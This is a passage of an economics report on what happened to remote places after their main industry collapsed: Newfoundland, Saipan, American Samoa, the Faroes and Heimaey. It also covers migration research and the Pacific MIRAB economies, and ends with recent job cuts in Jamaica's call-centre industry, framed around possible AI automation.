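Most of the layoffs in those studies hit areas that still had other large employers, but a few remote places have lost their main industry. Auditors and researchers have followed four of them: Newfoundland, Saipan, American Samoa and the Faroe Islands. None of the four lost its industry to software, but the records for each cover a decade or more, which is long enough to see who bore the loss and whether anything replaced the industry.

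### Newfoundland after the cod

In July 1992 Canada's fisheries minister, John Crosbie, banned commercial fishing for northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, an Atlantic province of about 568,000 people. Settlers had founded most of its coastal villages, called outports, to catch cod, and many outports had little else to sell. Crosbie expected the stock to recover within two years. *The Newfoundland Fishery and Economy Twenty Years after the Northern Cod Moratorium* (Schrank and Roy, 2013) found that it had not recovered 20 years later. Stocks of other groundfish, which live near the sea bed, collapsed too, and by 1994 the federal government had shut nearly all of Atlantic Canada's groundfish industry.

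About 27,900 people in the province qualified for the main aid programme, equal to nearly 14% of provincial employment at its 1990 peak of 206,000, though many had worked only part of the year and some went on fishing for other species. The outports depended on fish far more than the province as a whole. In 1991, fishing employed more than 20% of the labour force on the Northern Peninsula but only 2% on the Avalon Peninsula, which includes the capital, St. John's (Hamilton and Butler 2001, *Outport adaptations*).

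The people who lost their work were poorly placed to find other jobs. Human Resources Development Canada's *Evaluation of The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS)* (1998) describes the 40,025 people on the programme, 70% of whom lived in Newfoundland. Six in ten had worked in fish plants, 72% had not finished high school and half were 40 or older. Most plant workers belonged to a union and had earned C$10 an hour or more, while many other jobs near their homes paid close to the minimum wage.

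Income support started at once, at C$225 a week. In 1994 the government replaced its first, short-term schemes with The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS), which had a budget of C$1.9 billion and was due to run for up to five years. TAGS was meant both to pay people who had lost their income and to move them out of the groundfish industry, but these aims proved hard to combine. Each recipient had to agree a plan with a counsellor, which could include training, voluntary work or a subsidised job. The programme also paid moving costs and early pensions.

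The plan failed within a year because officials had budgeted for 30,000 people and 40,000 qualified. They had originally set aside C$689 million for income support and C$747 million for training and other active help. By autumn 1995 they expected income support to cost C$1.3 billion, had cut active help to C$285 million, and had stopped requiring everyone to take part. In 1996 they ended the training and moved the programme's closing date from 1999 to 1998.

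The evaluators counted a person as adjusted if they earned at least 80% of their old income from something other than groundfish and relied on unemployment insurance no more than before. In 1996 about 10,600 people, or 27% of everyone on TAGS, met this standard, but only 1,040 (3%) did so mainly through work outside the fishing industry. The rest had switched to other species such as crab, and most were ready to go back to groundfish if the fishery reopened.

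Training did little for people who stayed where there were no jobs. The evaluators identified about 4,800 people, mainly plant workers, who had taken courses and wanted to leave fishing but had not replaced their old income. They were the best educated of those still struggling, yet only 35% had any job in 1996, and those who worked outside fishing earned an average of C$8,000 that year. Regional development, the part of TAGS that might have created jobs for them, had 2.6% of the original budget and started late.

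Many people were also waiting for the cod to return. About half of TAGS recipients expected to be fishing or working in a fish plant in 2000. Plant owners often avoided telling staff that their jobs had gone for good. Workers feared losing their seniority if they took another job, and fishermen feared losing their licences. Many programme managers thought that the size and duration of the payments also discouraged people from leaving, but the evaluation could not test this. TAGS recipients were less likely to have a job than unemployment-insurance claimants of similar age and education in the same areas. Those claimants had not lost a whole industry, so the gap does not show whether TAGS helped or harmed.

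Canada's auditor general, Denis Desautels, told a parliamentary committee in October 1997 that the programme had not met its aims of restructuring the industry and helping workers adjust (Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans, *Evidence*, 1997). It had bought out only 545 groundfish licences. He also said that nobody would know the results of the adjustment measures, because the government had abandoned its efforts to evaluate them, but he had not concluded that income support was a mistake. An evaluation did come out the following year, without the detailed studies of training, income support and moving grants that the evaluators had planned.

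The province's population fell by 9.8% between 1991 and 2001. Rural settlements lost almost 48,000 people, or 18%, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Depopulation Impacts*. Few of those who left were the people who had lost their jobs. About 16,000 people left the province in 1995, while the evaluators estimated that only about 2,000 TAGS recipients and family members left between 1994 and 1996. Outport teenagers were the most likely to leave, often moving to St. John's to study and then to other provinces. Hamilton and Butler show that rural decline began in the mid-1980s, as fish became scarce, and that the ban accelerated it. They argue that the aid postponed much of the social damage and spread it over several years.

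Crab and shrimp multiplied as the cod that ate them disappeared, and within a few years they were bringing in about as much money as cod had. Far fewer people shared that money, because shrimp live farther offshore and require larger boats, and shellfish take less labour to process. The province had 25,160 fish-plant workers in 1990, 14,770 in 2002 and 9,214 in 2012. The richest quarter of its fishing areas landed 42% of the catch by value in 1986 and more than 55% by the late 1990s.

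Offshore oil production began in 1997, and by 2011 oil made up about a third of the province's GDP. Unemployment averaged 18.9% between 1990 and 1996 and fell to 12.5% in 2012, a level last seen in 1973. Most of the new work was in and around the capital, St. John's, where unemployment was 7.2% in 2012, the same as in Canada as a whole. On the Burin Peninsula, once one of the more prosperous rural areas, it was 18.8%. A plant worker who stayed in an outport might have seen no recovery in 20 years, even though the provincial figures had improved.

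### Saipan after the garment factories

Saipan is the main island of the Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory in the western Pacific. Its factories could send clothes to the American mainland without paying duty or facing the import quotas that limited Asian competitors. Most of that advantage disappeared when the worldwide quota system ended in 2005, and the industry had closed by 2009. At its height, garment-making supported about 21,600 jobs, nearly half of all employment, according to a study cited in Saipan Tribune's *U.S.-GAO report defies OIA findings*. That figure seems to include jobs that depended on the factories as well as jobs in them. The industry also supplied about US$51 million, or 22%, of the territorial government's 1998 budget.

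Most garment workers in the Northern Mariana Islands were foreigners on temporary permits. The territory ran its own immigration system from 1978 and used it to admit large numbers of workers. In 2005, foreign workers made up most of the labour force and outnumbered US citizens in the garment industry, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2009). Foreigners were roughly 75% of workers in 2002 and 53% in 2016, according to GAO's *Commonwealth of the Northern Mariana Islands* (2018). Their share was about a third from 2020 to 2024, and the workforce is now 56% smaller than in 2004, according to Isla Public Media (2026), reporting on a later GAO review.

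By a rough calculation from these figures, about 75 of every 100 workers in the early 2000s were foreign and 25 were American. For every 100 workers then, there are now 44, about 15 of them foreign and 29 American. The whole decline was among foreign workers, and the number of American workers rose slightly. Part of that rise may be foreign workers who gained permanent residence and were then counted as American. The dates also don't match exactly, but no plausible correction would change the overall picture.

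Saipan's unemployment statistics did not count garment workers on permits who lost their jobs and went home to China or the Philippines. The territory's census population fell 22%, from about 69,000 in 2000 to 54,000 in 2010. Residents who stayed lost customers and tenants, and the territory has no unemployment insurance of the kind that American states run. Its government had raised 87% of its general revenue locally, so it lost income as the economy shrank.

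Employment in the Northern Mariana Islands fell every year for nearly a decade and started to rise only in 2013. The territory then turned to a casino for growth. GAO's *Commonwealth of the Northern Mariana Islands* (2020) reports that GDP grew by about 28% in 2016 and 26% in 2017, then shrank by 20% after a typhoon in 2018. Pacific Island Times reports that it shrank by another 11.3% in 2019. Those two falls cancelled about three-quarters of the gain from 2016 and 2017. Then the pandemic stopped most tourism, and the casino closed in 2020 after three years in business.

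In GAO's *Commonwealth of the Northern Mariana Islands* (2026), local officials and business leaders said the territory would still need foreign workers because it has too few Americans to fill its current jobs. Saipan lost more than half of its workforce and still has a labour shortage, so its recovery looks very different when measured by unemployment among long-term residents than when measured by the number of jobs.

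### American Samoa's tuna canneries

One of the two tuna canneries in American Samoa, a US territory in the South Pacific, closed in 2009. Total employment fell by 19% between 2008 and 2009, and cannery employment fell by 55% between 2009 and 2010, according to GAO. Many of the cannery workers came from the neighbouring country of Samoa. A tsunami also struck the territory in September 2009, so the closure was not the only cause of the slump.

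GAO later reported that the canneries employed 14% of the workforce in 2014, and that since 2007 cannery employment had fallen 50% and total employment 4%. For every 100 jobs in 2007, there were therefore 96 in 2014, about 13 of them in canneries. Since cannery employment had halved, the canneries must have had about 27 of the original 100 jobs. They lost 13 or 14 of those jobs, but the total fell by only four, so other employers must have added about nine.

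Jobs in American Samoa recovered faster than in Newfoundland's outports, but incomes did worse. Workers' average earnings fell by about 11% after inflation between 2007 and 2014. According to GAO's *American Samoa* (2019), GDP fell by 18.2% between 2007 and 2017 and grew by 2.2% in 2018, which left it about 16% below its 2007 level. Cannery staff who kept their jobs did better than the average worker because Congress had raised the territory's minimum wage by more than inflation. Employers attributed most of their cost-cutting between 2010 and 2013 at least partly to those increases.

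No new export industry arrived. Another tuna company, Tri Marine, renovated the closed plant but shut it again in 2016, and StarKist, which ran the other cannery, then took over the building. SeafoodSource's *Upcoming minimum wage hike may doom tuna canning operations in American Samoa* puts cannery employment at about 4,500 in 2007 and 2,469 in 2018. The territory's government employed 42% of workers in 2014, and their wages did not rise and fall with the price of tuna.

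American Samoans can move to any US state without a visa. The census counted about 55,500 people in the territory in 2010 and 49,700 in 2020, a fall of 10%. These totals don't show how many people would have left even if both canneries had stayed open.

### The Faroe Islands' fishing and banking crisis

The economy of the Faroe Islands, a self-governing part of Denmark in the North Atlantic, declined further and faster than that of Newfoundland as a whole, but recovered much sooner. Faroese companies and the government had borrowed heavily in the 1980s to expand the fishing industry, which supplied 97% of exports. When catches fell, fishing companies went bankrupt and the banks that had lent to them failed. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that foreign debt reached US$1.13 billion in 1993, or more than US$22,000 per person in a population of under 50,000.

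Unemployment reached 20% in late 1993 and was often higher in the outlying islands, according to Lögberg-Heimskringla (1993), an Icelandic-Canadian newspaper. During the boom of the 1980s, employers had been so short of labour that they brought in thousands of foreign workers. The islands had introduced unemployment benefit only in 1992. About 3,000 people, more than 6% of the population, emigrated in a single year.

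Denmark already gave the Faroe Islands more than US$150 million a year, and its parliament approved another US$462 million to support businesses, more than US$9,000 per islander, but this didn't solve the problem. Danish politicians worried that an open-ended rescue would reward irresponsible borrowing, and the two governments argued about the cost until 1998, when they settled on a payment of 1.5 billion kroner, or 20% of the islands' GDP, according to VoxEU, an economics site. The recovery had already begun by then, so the payment cannot have started it.

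GDP per head in the Faroe Islands fell from US$20,126 in 1990 to US$16,374 in 1993 and passed its 1990 level in 1995, according to HistorySaid's *Faroe Islands GDP per Capita 1990s*, which uses World Bank figures. These figures somewhat overstate the speed of the recovery because they appear to ignore inflation, the dollar was weak in 1995, and GDP per head rises when people without work emigrate. But Danmarks Nationalbank's *The Economic Situation in the Faroe Islands* describes exceptionally strong growth from 1995 to 2002, before the economy shrank in 2003.

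The islands use Danish currency, so they could not devalue. They adjusted by spending less, partly because so many people had left. Imports fell sharply, and companies sold ships and equipment they no longer needed to buyers abroad. VoxEU reports a surplus with the rest of the world averaging 13% of GDP a year for a decade, which paid off the public debt. Most importantly, fishing revived, so the islanders could return to work they already knew.

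### The cases side by side

The table uses the best available measure for each place. Because these measures differ, the rows are more useful for comparing the kind of loss than its exact size.

| | Newfoundland | Saipan and the Northern Marianas | American Samoa | Faroe Islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and shock | Groundfish, closed from 1992 | Garments, gone by 2009 | Tuna canning, closures in 2009 and 2016 | Fishing and banking, early 1990s |
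| Size of the loss | Displaced workers equal to 14% of provincial jobs | Industry had supported nearly half of all jobs | Canneries cut about 13 of every 100 jobs in the territory, 2007–2014 | Unemployment of 17–20% |
| Who held the jobs | Outport residents, many without a high-school education | Mostly foreign workers on permits | Many workers from independent Samoa | Mostly islanders |
| Support | C$3.1 billion in three programmes across Atlantic Canada | No unemployment insurance | No unemployment insurance, but a large public payroll | Danish grants and rescue money, new unemployment benefit |
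| Departures | Rural population down 18%, 1991–2001 | Population down 22%, 2000–2010 | Population down 10%, 2010–2020 | More than 6% of people in a single year |
| What came next | Crab, shrimp and oil | Tourism and a short-lived casino | A smaller tuna industry | Fishing again |
| Recovery | Provincial unemployment at its lowest since 1973 after 20 years, but not in rural areas | Workforce still 56% smaller after about 20 years | Jobs nearly recovered by 2014, GDP still 16% down in 2018 | Income per head recovered by 1995 |

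### What coal miners lost

The four histories show what happened after each closure, but not what would have happened without it. Studies of coal miners can better estimate that by comparing miners with similar people whose jobs survived. *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) compares miners displaced by the rapid closure of British pits in the 1980s and 1990s with closely matched manual workers in manufacturing. Changes that affected all manual workers, such as recessions, should therefore largely cancel out.

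In the first year, miners' earnings fell by 80–90% relative to those of the matched workers. The wages of miners who found another job fell by 40%, to 60% of their old level, so these figures imply that only about one miner in six to one in three was working (0.10 ÷ 0.6 and 0.20 ÷ 0.6). The miners' losses were still significant 15 years later. For Swedish workers in ordinary closures, losses were 24% in the first year and 8% after ten years.

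British coalfields were seldom remote, and miners had the same welfare state as everyone else, so losses this large can happen without isolation. It was enough that a whole industry closed at once and few other employers wanted the miners' skills. These estimates are considerably higher than those from most other displacement studies, so coal is closer to the worst case than to a typical one.

In *Trapped or Transferred* (2026), Hyun studied 1.35 million American workers who had left jobs in coal, oil and gas extraction between 1999 and 2019. Their earnings fell gradually for seven years after local demand for their work dropped, and had only partly recovered after ten. Workers who stayed in fossil fuels lost nearly twice as much as those who switched industries. Those who switched may have had more transferable skills to begin with, so the gap doesn't prove that leaving early would have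 halved everyone's losses. But it does suggest that fishery workers lost income by waiting for the cod to return.

Hyun explains that extraction workers get stuck because mines and wells cannot move, a few employers provide most local jobs, and skills such as running a longwall, the machine that cuts a coal seam, are of little use elsewhere. Call-centre staff on a small island have more general skills but would also have few other employers to turn to.

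### Why some places recovered faster

The Faroes recovered fastest because their fish came back. Newfoundland's cod did not, and although crab, shrimp and oil restored much of the province's income, they employed different people, often in different places. The Northern Marianas tried to build a replacement industry and lost it within three years. If AI takes over an island's call-centre work, there is little reason to expect the jobs to return as fish stocks sometimes do, so Newfoundland is probably a better guide than the Faroes. But Newfoundland also had an oil field open five years after the cod collapse, which other islands have no reason to expect.

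Outside money eased the loss, but no case shows that it created a new industry. TAGS cost about C$47,000 per recipient and paid many households to stay in villages where the work had gone. Staying had value in itself, particularly for people in their fifties, but plant workers who had retrained had nowhere to use their training. Danish money reduced the Faroes' debts and kept public services running until fishing revived. If the fish had not returned, that money might only have delayed the decline by a few years, as aid did in Newfoundland.

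The effects of the job losses depended heavily on who held the jobs. Temporary workers accounted for most of the fall in Saipan's employment, and much of the hardship moved abroad with them. This protected American residents, but it also means that a place with many migrant workers can seem to cope well when those workers have not. When a call centre that hires mainly local school-leavers cuts jobs, most of the loss stays in the local economy because its staff already live there.

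The right to emigrate cannot explain the differences, because people in all four places could move to a larger, richer economy. Newfoundlanders could go to Ontario and Alberta, Faroese people could settle in Denmark, and residents of the two American territories who were US citizens or nationals could move to any state. Few of Newfoundland's displaced workers moved away, but their children did. We would need evidence on individuals to know whether moving made people better off and how it affected those who stayed.

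### What these cases cannot prove

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of four or more possible causes. The Faroes had returning fish, Danish money and heavy emigration at the same time, so nobody can say how quickly they would have recovered with only two of the three. Canada was also in recession when the cod fishery closed, and the Northern Marianas suffered a typhoon and a pandemic before they could recover from the loss of their garment industry. The British miners' study can estimate the losses from displacement because it has a comparison group, which none of the four islands has.

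The choice of cases also biases the picture toward bad outcomes. These closures are well documented partly because they were disasters and governments ordered audits and evaluations in response. An island that lost a cannery and found another employer within two years would have attracted little attention. St Lucia's shifts from one main export to the next left economists much less to measure.

But each of the four places belonged to a richer country that sent money, set some of its rules and admitted its emigrants. Most independent island states lack that backing, so they would probably find it harder to survive the loss of a main industry than these four places did.

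## How far moving away helps, and what it does to those who stay

Newfoundland, Saipan, American Samoa and the Faroe Islands all lost people after their main industries shrank, but their records do not show whether those who left did better elsewhere. Economists long thought that regions recovered from job losses mainly because people moved away. Later research suggests that people leave more slowly than economists had thought, and that the young gain far more from moving than their parents do.

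### How quickly people leave

The older view comes mostly from *Regional Evolutions* (Blanchard and Katz, 1992), a study of American states from 1950 to 1990. It estimated that for every 100 jobs a state lost relative to the rest of the country, 30 more people were unemployed in the first year, five had dropped out of the labour force, and migration had reduced the population by 65. Unemployment was back to normal after five to seven years because the population had shrunk, but the jobs had not returned. A state that initially lost 1% of its jobs ended up with about 1.3% fewer permanently.

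Wages also fell, and took about ten years to recover. Lower wages drew in some employers, but not enough to replace the lost jobs. House prices fell too, so what people could buy with their pay changed little. Blanchard and Katz concluded that people left more because of unemployment than because of low wages.

They did not count movers directly. They estimated migration as the part of the job loss that did not show up as unemployment or as people leaving the labour force, and they assumed that unexpected changes in employment came from employers. That assumption can be wrong. If 1,000 workers leave Ohio because they prefer the weather in Florida, Ohio's employment and population both fall by 1,000, and the method treats this as 1,000 lost jobs followed by 1,000 departures.

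Dao, Furceri and Loungani (2017), in *Regional Labor Market Adjustment in the United States*, checked the older result against records of actual moves between states. They also used a shift-share measure to isolate job losses caused by a state's mix of industries. In the first year after a shock, they found no statistically significant net departures, and almost the whole shock became unemployment. People still left in the longer run, which agrees with the core of the older result. But this response had weakened since the early 1990s, entirely because fewer people were leaving states that did badly. In recessions, more people moved to the states that were doing relatively well, while departures from the worst-hit states rose less and came late.

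Slow out-migration does the most harm when a place keeps losing jobs. *The Persistence of Local Joblessness* (Amior and Manning, 2018) describes a "race" between jobs and people in American commuting zones. People respond strongly to job losses by moving, but population always lags behind employment because declining places keep losing jobs. Suppose a town has 10,000 people of working age and 7,500 jobs, and loses 200 jobs a year for ten years. To keep its employment rate at 75%, about 267 people would have to leave every year. If only half of the surplus, including those left over from earlier years, leaves each year, the town will have lost 2,400 people after ten years and its employment rate will be 72%. An island that depends on call centres could face similar repeated losses if software took over text chats first, then phone calls, and later insurance claims.

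Low-paid workers are especially slow to leave. In *The Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks*, Matthew Notowidigdo argued that the cost of moving explains this less than the fall in rents and rise in government transfers where they live, which make up for more of a low-paid worker's loss than a graduate's. On this account, staying can be a reasonable choice for renters. Homeowners, however, lose part of the savings that would have paid for a move when house prices fall.

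Moving also has costs. In a chapter of the OECD's 2026 *Employment Outlook*, Königs, Pinto and colleagues list expensive housing in stronger regions, childcare costs, and welfare benefits that people lose if they change region. Weak regions tend to border other weak regions, so a worker may have to move far to find a much better job market.

### The eruption on Heimaey

Comparing people who leave with people who stay does not show what moving does, because the two groups differ in other ways. *The Gift of Moving* (Nakamura, Sigurdsson and Steinsson, 2016) examines a case where something close to chance decided who left. In January 1973 a volcanic fissure opened on Heimaey, an island off southern Iceland with a fishing town of 5,200 people. Everyone got off the island within four hours. Over the next five months, lava and ash destroyed about 30% of the town's 1,400 homes.

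The economy survived. The new lava improved the harbour, and by 1974 the fishing companies were back at their normal output. A government fund paid the owners of destroyed houses the replacement cost, less any mortgage. By the end of 1975, 42% of the people from destroyed houses had not come back, compared with 27% of the people whose houses survived. The two groups had lived in houses worth about the same, and the adults were similar in age, schooling and number of children.

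The researchers then followed both groups through tax records from 1981 to 2014. Among those who were under 25 at the time of the eruption, people from destroyed houses earned an average of $3,037 a year more, in 2014 prices. Losing the house raised the share who moved away by 11.4 percentage points. If moving accounts for the whole difference in earnings, the average gain for each person who moved because of the lava was 3,037 ÷ 0.114, or about $26,600 a year. The table gives the estimates after adjusting for age, sex and ties to the island.

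| | Under 25 in 1973 | 25 or older in 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly earnings, house survived | $33,347 | $28,089 |
| Effect of losing the house on the chance of moving | +12.5 points | +20.0 points |
| Effect of losing the house on yearly earnings | +$3,408 | −$725 |
| Effect of moving on yearly earnings | +$27,532 | −$3,931 |
| Standard error of that effect | $13,146 | $5,374 |
| Effect of moving on years of schooling | +3.5 | +0.8 (could be chance) |

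The young movers had an estimated gain equal to 83% of the comparison group's earnings. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% range of about $1,800 to $53,300 a year, and Nakamura and colleagues (2022) stress this uncertainty in the published version. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. For people aged 25 and over, the estimated loss is small enough to be due to chance.

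Children under ten did not gain more than teenagers and young adults, so the gain seems to have depended on whether someone had already settled on a career. Most of the extra schooling came from finishing junior college, which Icelanders usually attend from 16 to 20. The movers earned less than the others until their mid-twenties, while they were studying, but more after that, and the gap reached about $50,000 a year at age 50. Discounted at 4% a year, the lifetime gain in earnings was worth about $444,000 to an 18-year-old. The movers were also less likely to die before 50 or to draw a pension early because of illness.

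These gains are surprising because the Westman Islands were one of the richest places in Iceland. Average earnings there were higher than in the Reykjavik area in most years, and most movers went to places with lower average pay. Nakamura and colleagues explain this by comparative advantage. Fishing and fish processing provided about 70% of income on the islands and less than 15% in the country as a whole. A teenager who would make a good skipper would do well to stay, but one with a gift for law or computing has little use for it there. High average pay on the islands therefore didn't mean that everyone was better off staying.

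For the same reason, the estimate applies only to people who stayed away because their houses were destroyed. These people came disproportionately from educated families. Islanders well suited to fishing might have lost by moving. Comparing everyone who left with everyone who stayed would not have shown the gain, since leavers earned about $1,900 a year less.

Despite the large gains, many families had not moved earlier, perhaps because parents made the decision and bore any downsides, while their children benefited decades later. Some parents may not have known what their children stood to gain. Money mattered too. In Columbia Business School's *The Gift of Moving* (2018), Nakamura credits the compensation fund with giving families the means to move if they wanted to.

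When an island loses its call centre, nobody pays owners the replacement value of houses they can't sell, as they did on Heimaey, so fewer families could afford to leave. But a displaced 45-year-old might gain more from moving than the Icelandic parents did, because the fishermen had jobs to come back to and the call-centre worker does not. Heimaey's young people also had expanding office professions to move into, and young people leaving now may have fewer such openings if AI also cuts junior hiring in the cities.

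### Islands whose people may work elsewhere

The Icelanders moved within their own country. For many small islands, the nearest large labour market is abroad, and what happens after job losses depends on whether islanders have the right to enter it. *The MIRAB Economy in South Pacific Microstates* (Bertram and Watters, 1985) compared five Pacific island groups with different rights to settle abroad. People from the Cook Islands, Niue and Tokelau could settle in New Zealand. People from Kiribati and Tuvalu, which had been a British colony, had no similar right, and those who worked abroad were mostly sailors or phosphate miners.

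Bertram and Watters introduced the MIRAB label for economies that live on migration, remittances, aid and bureaucracy. Foreign grants pay for a government much larger than the islands could afford on their own, and nearly every family has somebody on its payroll. Together with the money that relatives send home, this aid pays for imports that the islands' exports could never cover. Bertram and Watters described the family as a "transnational corporation of kin" that places its members wherever they can earn most.

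| | Island-born people living abroad | Remittances as share of imports | Aid as share of imports, early 1980s | Government share of paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niue | 61% (1981) | 4% | 134% | Over 85% |
| Tokelau | 45% (1981) | 14% | 46% | Over 90% |
| Cook Islands | 44% (1981) | 14% | 38% | About 52% |
| Tuvalu | 15% (1979) | 20% | 116% | Over 60% |
| Kiribati | 4% (1979) | 8% | 74% | 80% |

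Only 7% of Niueans lived in New Zealand in 1951, so more than half of the island's people emigrated within a generation. But freedom to leave did not bring in the most money per migrant. In the early 1980s, each Kiribati migrant sent home about A$870 a year, and each Niuean only NZ$59. Kiribati's migrants had temporary jobs and were under strong pressure to bring their wages back, while Niueans had taken their children with them and had fewer reasons to send anything. In fact, money tended to flow from Niue to relatives in New Zealand. A government that hopes remittances will replace a lost industry therefore cannot assume they will grow in step with emigration.

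In all five places aid was worth more than remittances, so the system depended at least as much on foreign governments as on migrants. Sceptics suggested renaming it MIRAGE, but Bertram and Watters expected it to last. *The MIRAB economy in the twenty-first century* (2021) explains that it could last because people already abroad keep sending remittances and help new migrants settle, while aid keeps paying for public jobs. Devpolicy's *Mired in MIRAB* (2020) describes the model as still in use, though the Cook Islands, Fiji and Palau have become less dependent on aid and remittances.

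*Remittances in the South Pacific*, which draws mainly on Tonga and Samoa, reports that emigration reduced unemployment in the islands and that remittances raised living standards. But local production suffered, because families grow less for sale when they can earn more from a government job or work in Auckland. Niue's export earnings had not grown in real terms for 80 years. Bertram and Watters also point out that most families still had land and fishing grounds that met their basic needs. A laid-off call-centre worker renting a home in a Caribbean town does not have these to fall back on.

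Citizens of three other Pacific countries, the Marshall Islands, the Federated States of Micronesia and Palau, have similar access to the United States. Under agreements called the Compacts of Free Association, they may live and work there without a visa, and the United States gives their governments grants and is responsible for their defence. The Marshall Islands' population fell by a fifth between the 2011 and 2021 censuses, from about 53,000 to 42,000.

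Tuvaluans gained a more limited route abroad in 2024, when their country's Falepili Union treaty with Australia came into force. Up to 280 a year can become permanent residents of Australia without a job offer. Rising seas were the main reason for the treaty, but it also lets people leave for work. Tuvalu has around 10,000 people, so it could lose nearly 3% of its population a year under the treaty, before counting births and returns. Applications for the first ballot, in 2025, included family members and covered more than four-fifths of the population.

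Migration under a fixed quota is a poor remedy for sudden job losses. If an employer in Tuvalu laid off 500 people, the ballot would still admit the same number as before, and most winners would be people who had not lost a job. The ballot's advantage is that it selects at random, whereas nurses and accountants tend to go first when foreign employers choose.

### What departures do to the place

Fewer than 3% of people in rich countries change region in a year, according to the OECD's *Why the place people live has a big impact on their employment* (2026), and many of those moves offset each other. Königs and colleagues find that regions with persistently low employment lose a net 0.25% of their population a year to the rest of the country, about a tenth of the rate at which the Marshall Islands' population shrank.

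If a region with 1,000 people of working age, 600 of them in work, lost 2.5 jobless people a year for ten years, its employment rate would rise from 60% to 61.5%. The average gap between the strongest and weakest fifths of regions is 11.4 points, so even this favourable case would narrow it only slightly. If seven in ten of the leavers had jobs, and those jobs disappeared with them, the rate would instead fall to 59.7%.

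People who leave weak regions tend to be younger and better educated than those who stay. Königs and colleagues followed everyone in the weakest regions of Belgium and Estonia for a year. People aged 45 to 54 were almost 70% less likely to leave than those aged 25 to 34. People without a degree were about 6% less likely to leave than graduates in Belgium and 20% less likely in Estonia. Unemployed Belgians were 11.5% less likely to leave than Belgians with jobs, while in Estonia there was no difference. This is why OECD (2026) concludes that mobility on its own cannot close regional gaps in employment and "can even widen them".

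That conclusion depends on what happens to the jobs that leavers give up. If a shop manager moves away and an unemployed neighbour takes over, the neighbour gains. But if a nurse leaves, a laid-off clerk cannot take over, and the clinic may close a ward. Smaller places are less likely to have a suitable replacement, so a departure that helps a town can hurt an island. The Belgian and Estonian records show who left but not who replaced them.

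*Residential mobility in the UK* (Langella and Manning, 2019) found that high unemployment encourages people to leave an area but deters people from moving in even more strongly. Younger and better-educated people are also willing to move further. A declining island could run short of teachers even if none moved away, because it could no longer attract replacements from the mainland.

Schools and clinics cost almost as much to run for a smaller population. For example, on an island of 3,000 people, half of them working, a clinic with running costs of £600,000 a year would cost £200 per resident, or £400 per worker. If 600 people left and 450 of them were workers, the cost would rise to £250 per resident and £571 per worker. Eventually the clinic cuts its hours or the school loses its older classes, and families with children have a new reason to leave.

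An independent island has no larger country's budget to absorb the difference, so it has to raise taxes, cut services or find a donor. Bertram and Watters cite a calculation for Niue in 1978, when aid officials hoped the island would eventually support itself. To do so, Niue would have needed another $1.8 million a year, or about $450 per resident. For an average family of six, that came to $2,700, more than its cash income. Niue kept its services because New Zealand continued to pay for them.

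### The islanders and the island

Whether emigration has worked depends on whether the people who left are counted. Between 1951 and 1981, the number of Niue-born people rose by 71%, from 4,883 to 8,369, but the number still living in Niue fell by 28%, and statistics for Niue itself show only that decline.

Migration can raise the average income of an island's original residents while shrinking its economy. Suppose 2,000 of an island's 10,000 people leave, and their incomes double from $10,000 to $20,000 a year. The incomes of those who stay fall by 5%, because there are fewer customers and taxes are higher. The average income of the original 10,000 rises 16% to $11,600, but total income on the island falls by 24%. An economist tracking all 10,000 people would call this a success, but it would be a crisis for the island's finance minister, who can tax only the residents. These figures can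 also hide larger losses for some who stay, such as a 70-year-old widow whose clinic has closed and whose children have moved abroad and send no money.

In *The Mirab Model Twelve Years On*, Bertram describes a kind of migration that scatters people but keeps their families and communities whole. The hundreds of thousands of visits between New Zealand and the islands in the 1960s and 1970s support this view. But relatives can keep visiting only while somebody runs the airstrip and the guesthouse, and migrants' children, who grow up elsewhere, may feel less obliged to send money or return. A language or a way of holding land in common may also need enough people living in one place to survive.

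Helping people leave an island can therefore make it harder for the island to survive, especially when the help mainly reaches the young. But the Icelandic evidence suggests that refusing this help would leave some of the island's children much worse off. The OECD (2026) recommends both removing barriers to moving, such as housing costs and benefits that people cannot take with them, and creating good jobs where people already live, because moving is not feasible for many of them. Older displaced workers seem to gain least from leaving, so they depend most on local jobs.

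## Whether AI job losses are following the pattern of earlier shocks

Jamaica is a good place to look for evidence that AI is replacing call-centre staff. Its outsourcing companies, which answer phones and process paperwork mainly for firms in the United States and Canada, have cut between a fifth and a third of their jobs since 2023–24. Jamaicans disagree about whether AI caused any of those losses.

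### What Jamaica lost

Jamaica's outsourcing industry grew from 12,500 workers in 2012 to more than 60,000 after the pandemic, according to Yoni Epstein, founder of the Jamaican company itel, in *How Jamaica Plans to Win Back 10K BPO Jobs* (Sharma, 2026). Wayne Sinclair, the outgoing president of the industry's association, put the peak at 60,000–65,000 and the workforce in July 2026 at about 40,000 (*Global services workforce in decline*, Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). The industry was still the country's second-largest employer and third-largest source of foreign exchange.

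Other counts give a smaller fall. Columnist Yaneek Page describes a drop from 62,000 to under 50,000 jobs in two years in the Jamaica Gleaner's *BPO Transition* (2026). Williams's *Jamaica Call Center Sector Sheds US$220M, 5,000 Jobs* (2026) puts the loss in the year to March 2026 alone at 5,000. Outsource Accelerator, a trade site, gave a total of 50,000 when Sinclair was new in the post, which is hard to reconcile with a peak above 60,000 at about that time.

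*As BPO contracts, workers must prepare for change* (Gyles, 2026) reports that the number of companies fell from more than 90 to about 70 in the two years to March 2026, but Outsource Accelerator had already counted 70 in its earlier report. Sinclair says that some companies left, but that lost or smaller contracts reduced the workforce more. At the peak, 15 to 20 companies employed about 75% of the workers, or roughly 2,300 to 3,100 each, so a few decisions in foreign head offices could account for much of the decline.

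Earnings in Jamaica's outsourcing industry fell by 10% in 2025, to about US$900 million, of which Epstein estimates US$504 million went on wages, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). That is roughly US$10,000–12,600 per job, so losing 20,000 jobs would cut Jamaicans' pay by US$200–250 million a year. The industry's spending fell from about US$1 billion to US$780 million in the year to March 2026, according to government figures. Women held 71% of the jobs in 2024, and 97% of workers did basic outsourcing instead of specialised work such as financial analysis, according to the Jamaica Observer's *The future of Montego Bay's BPO industry* (2024).

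### Hurricane, costs or AI

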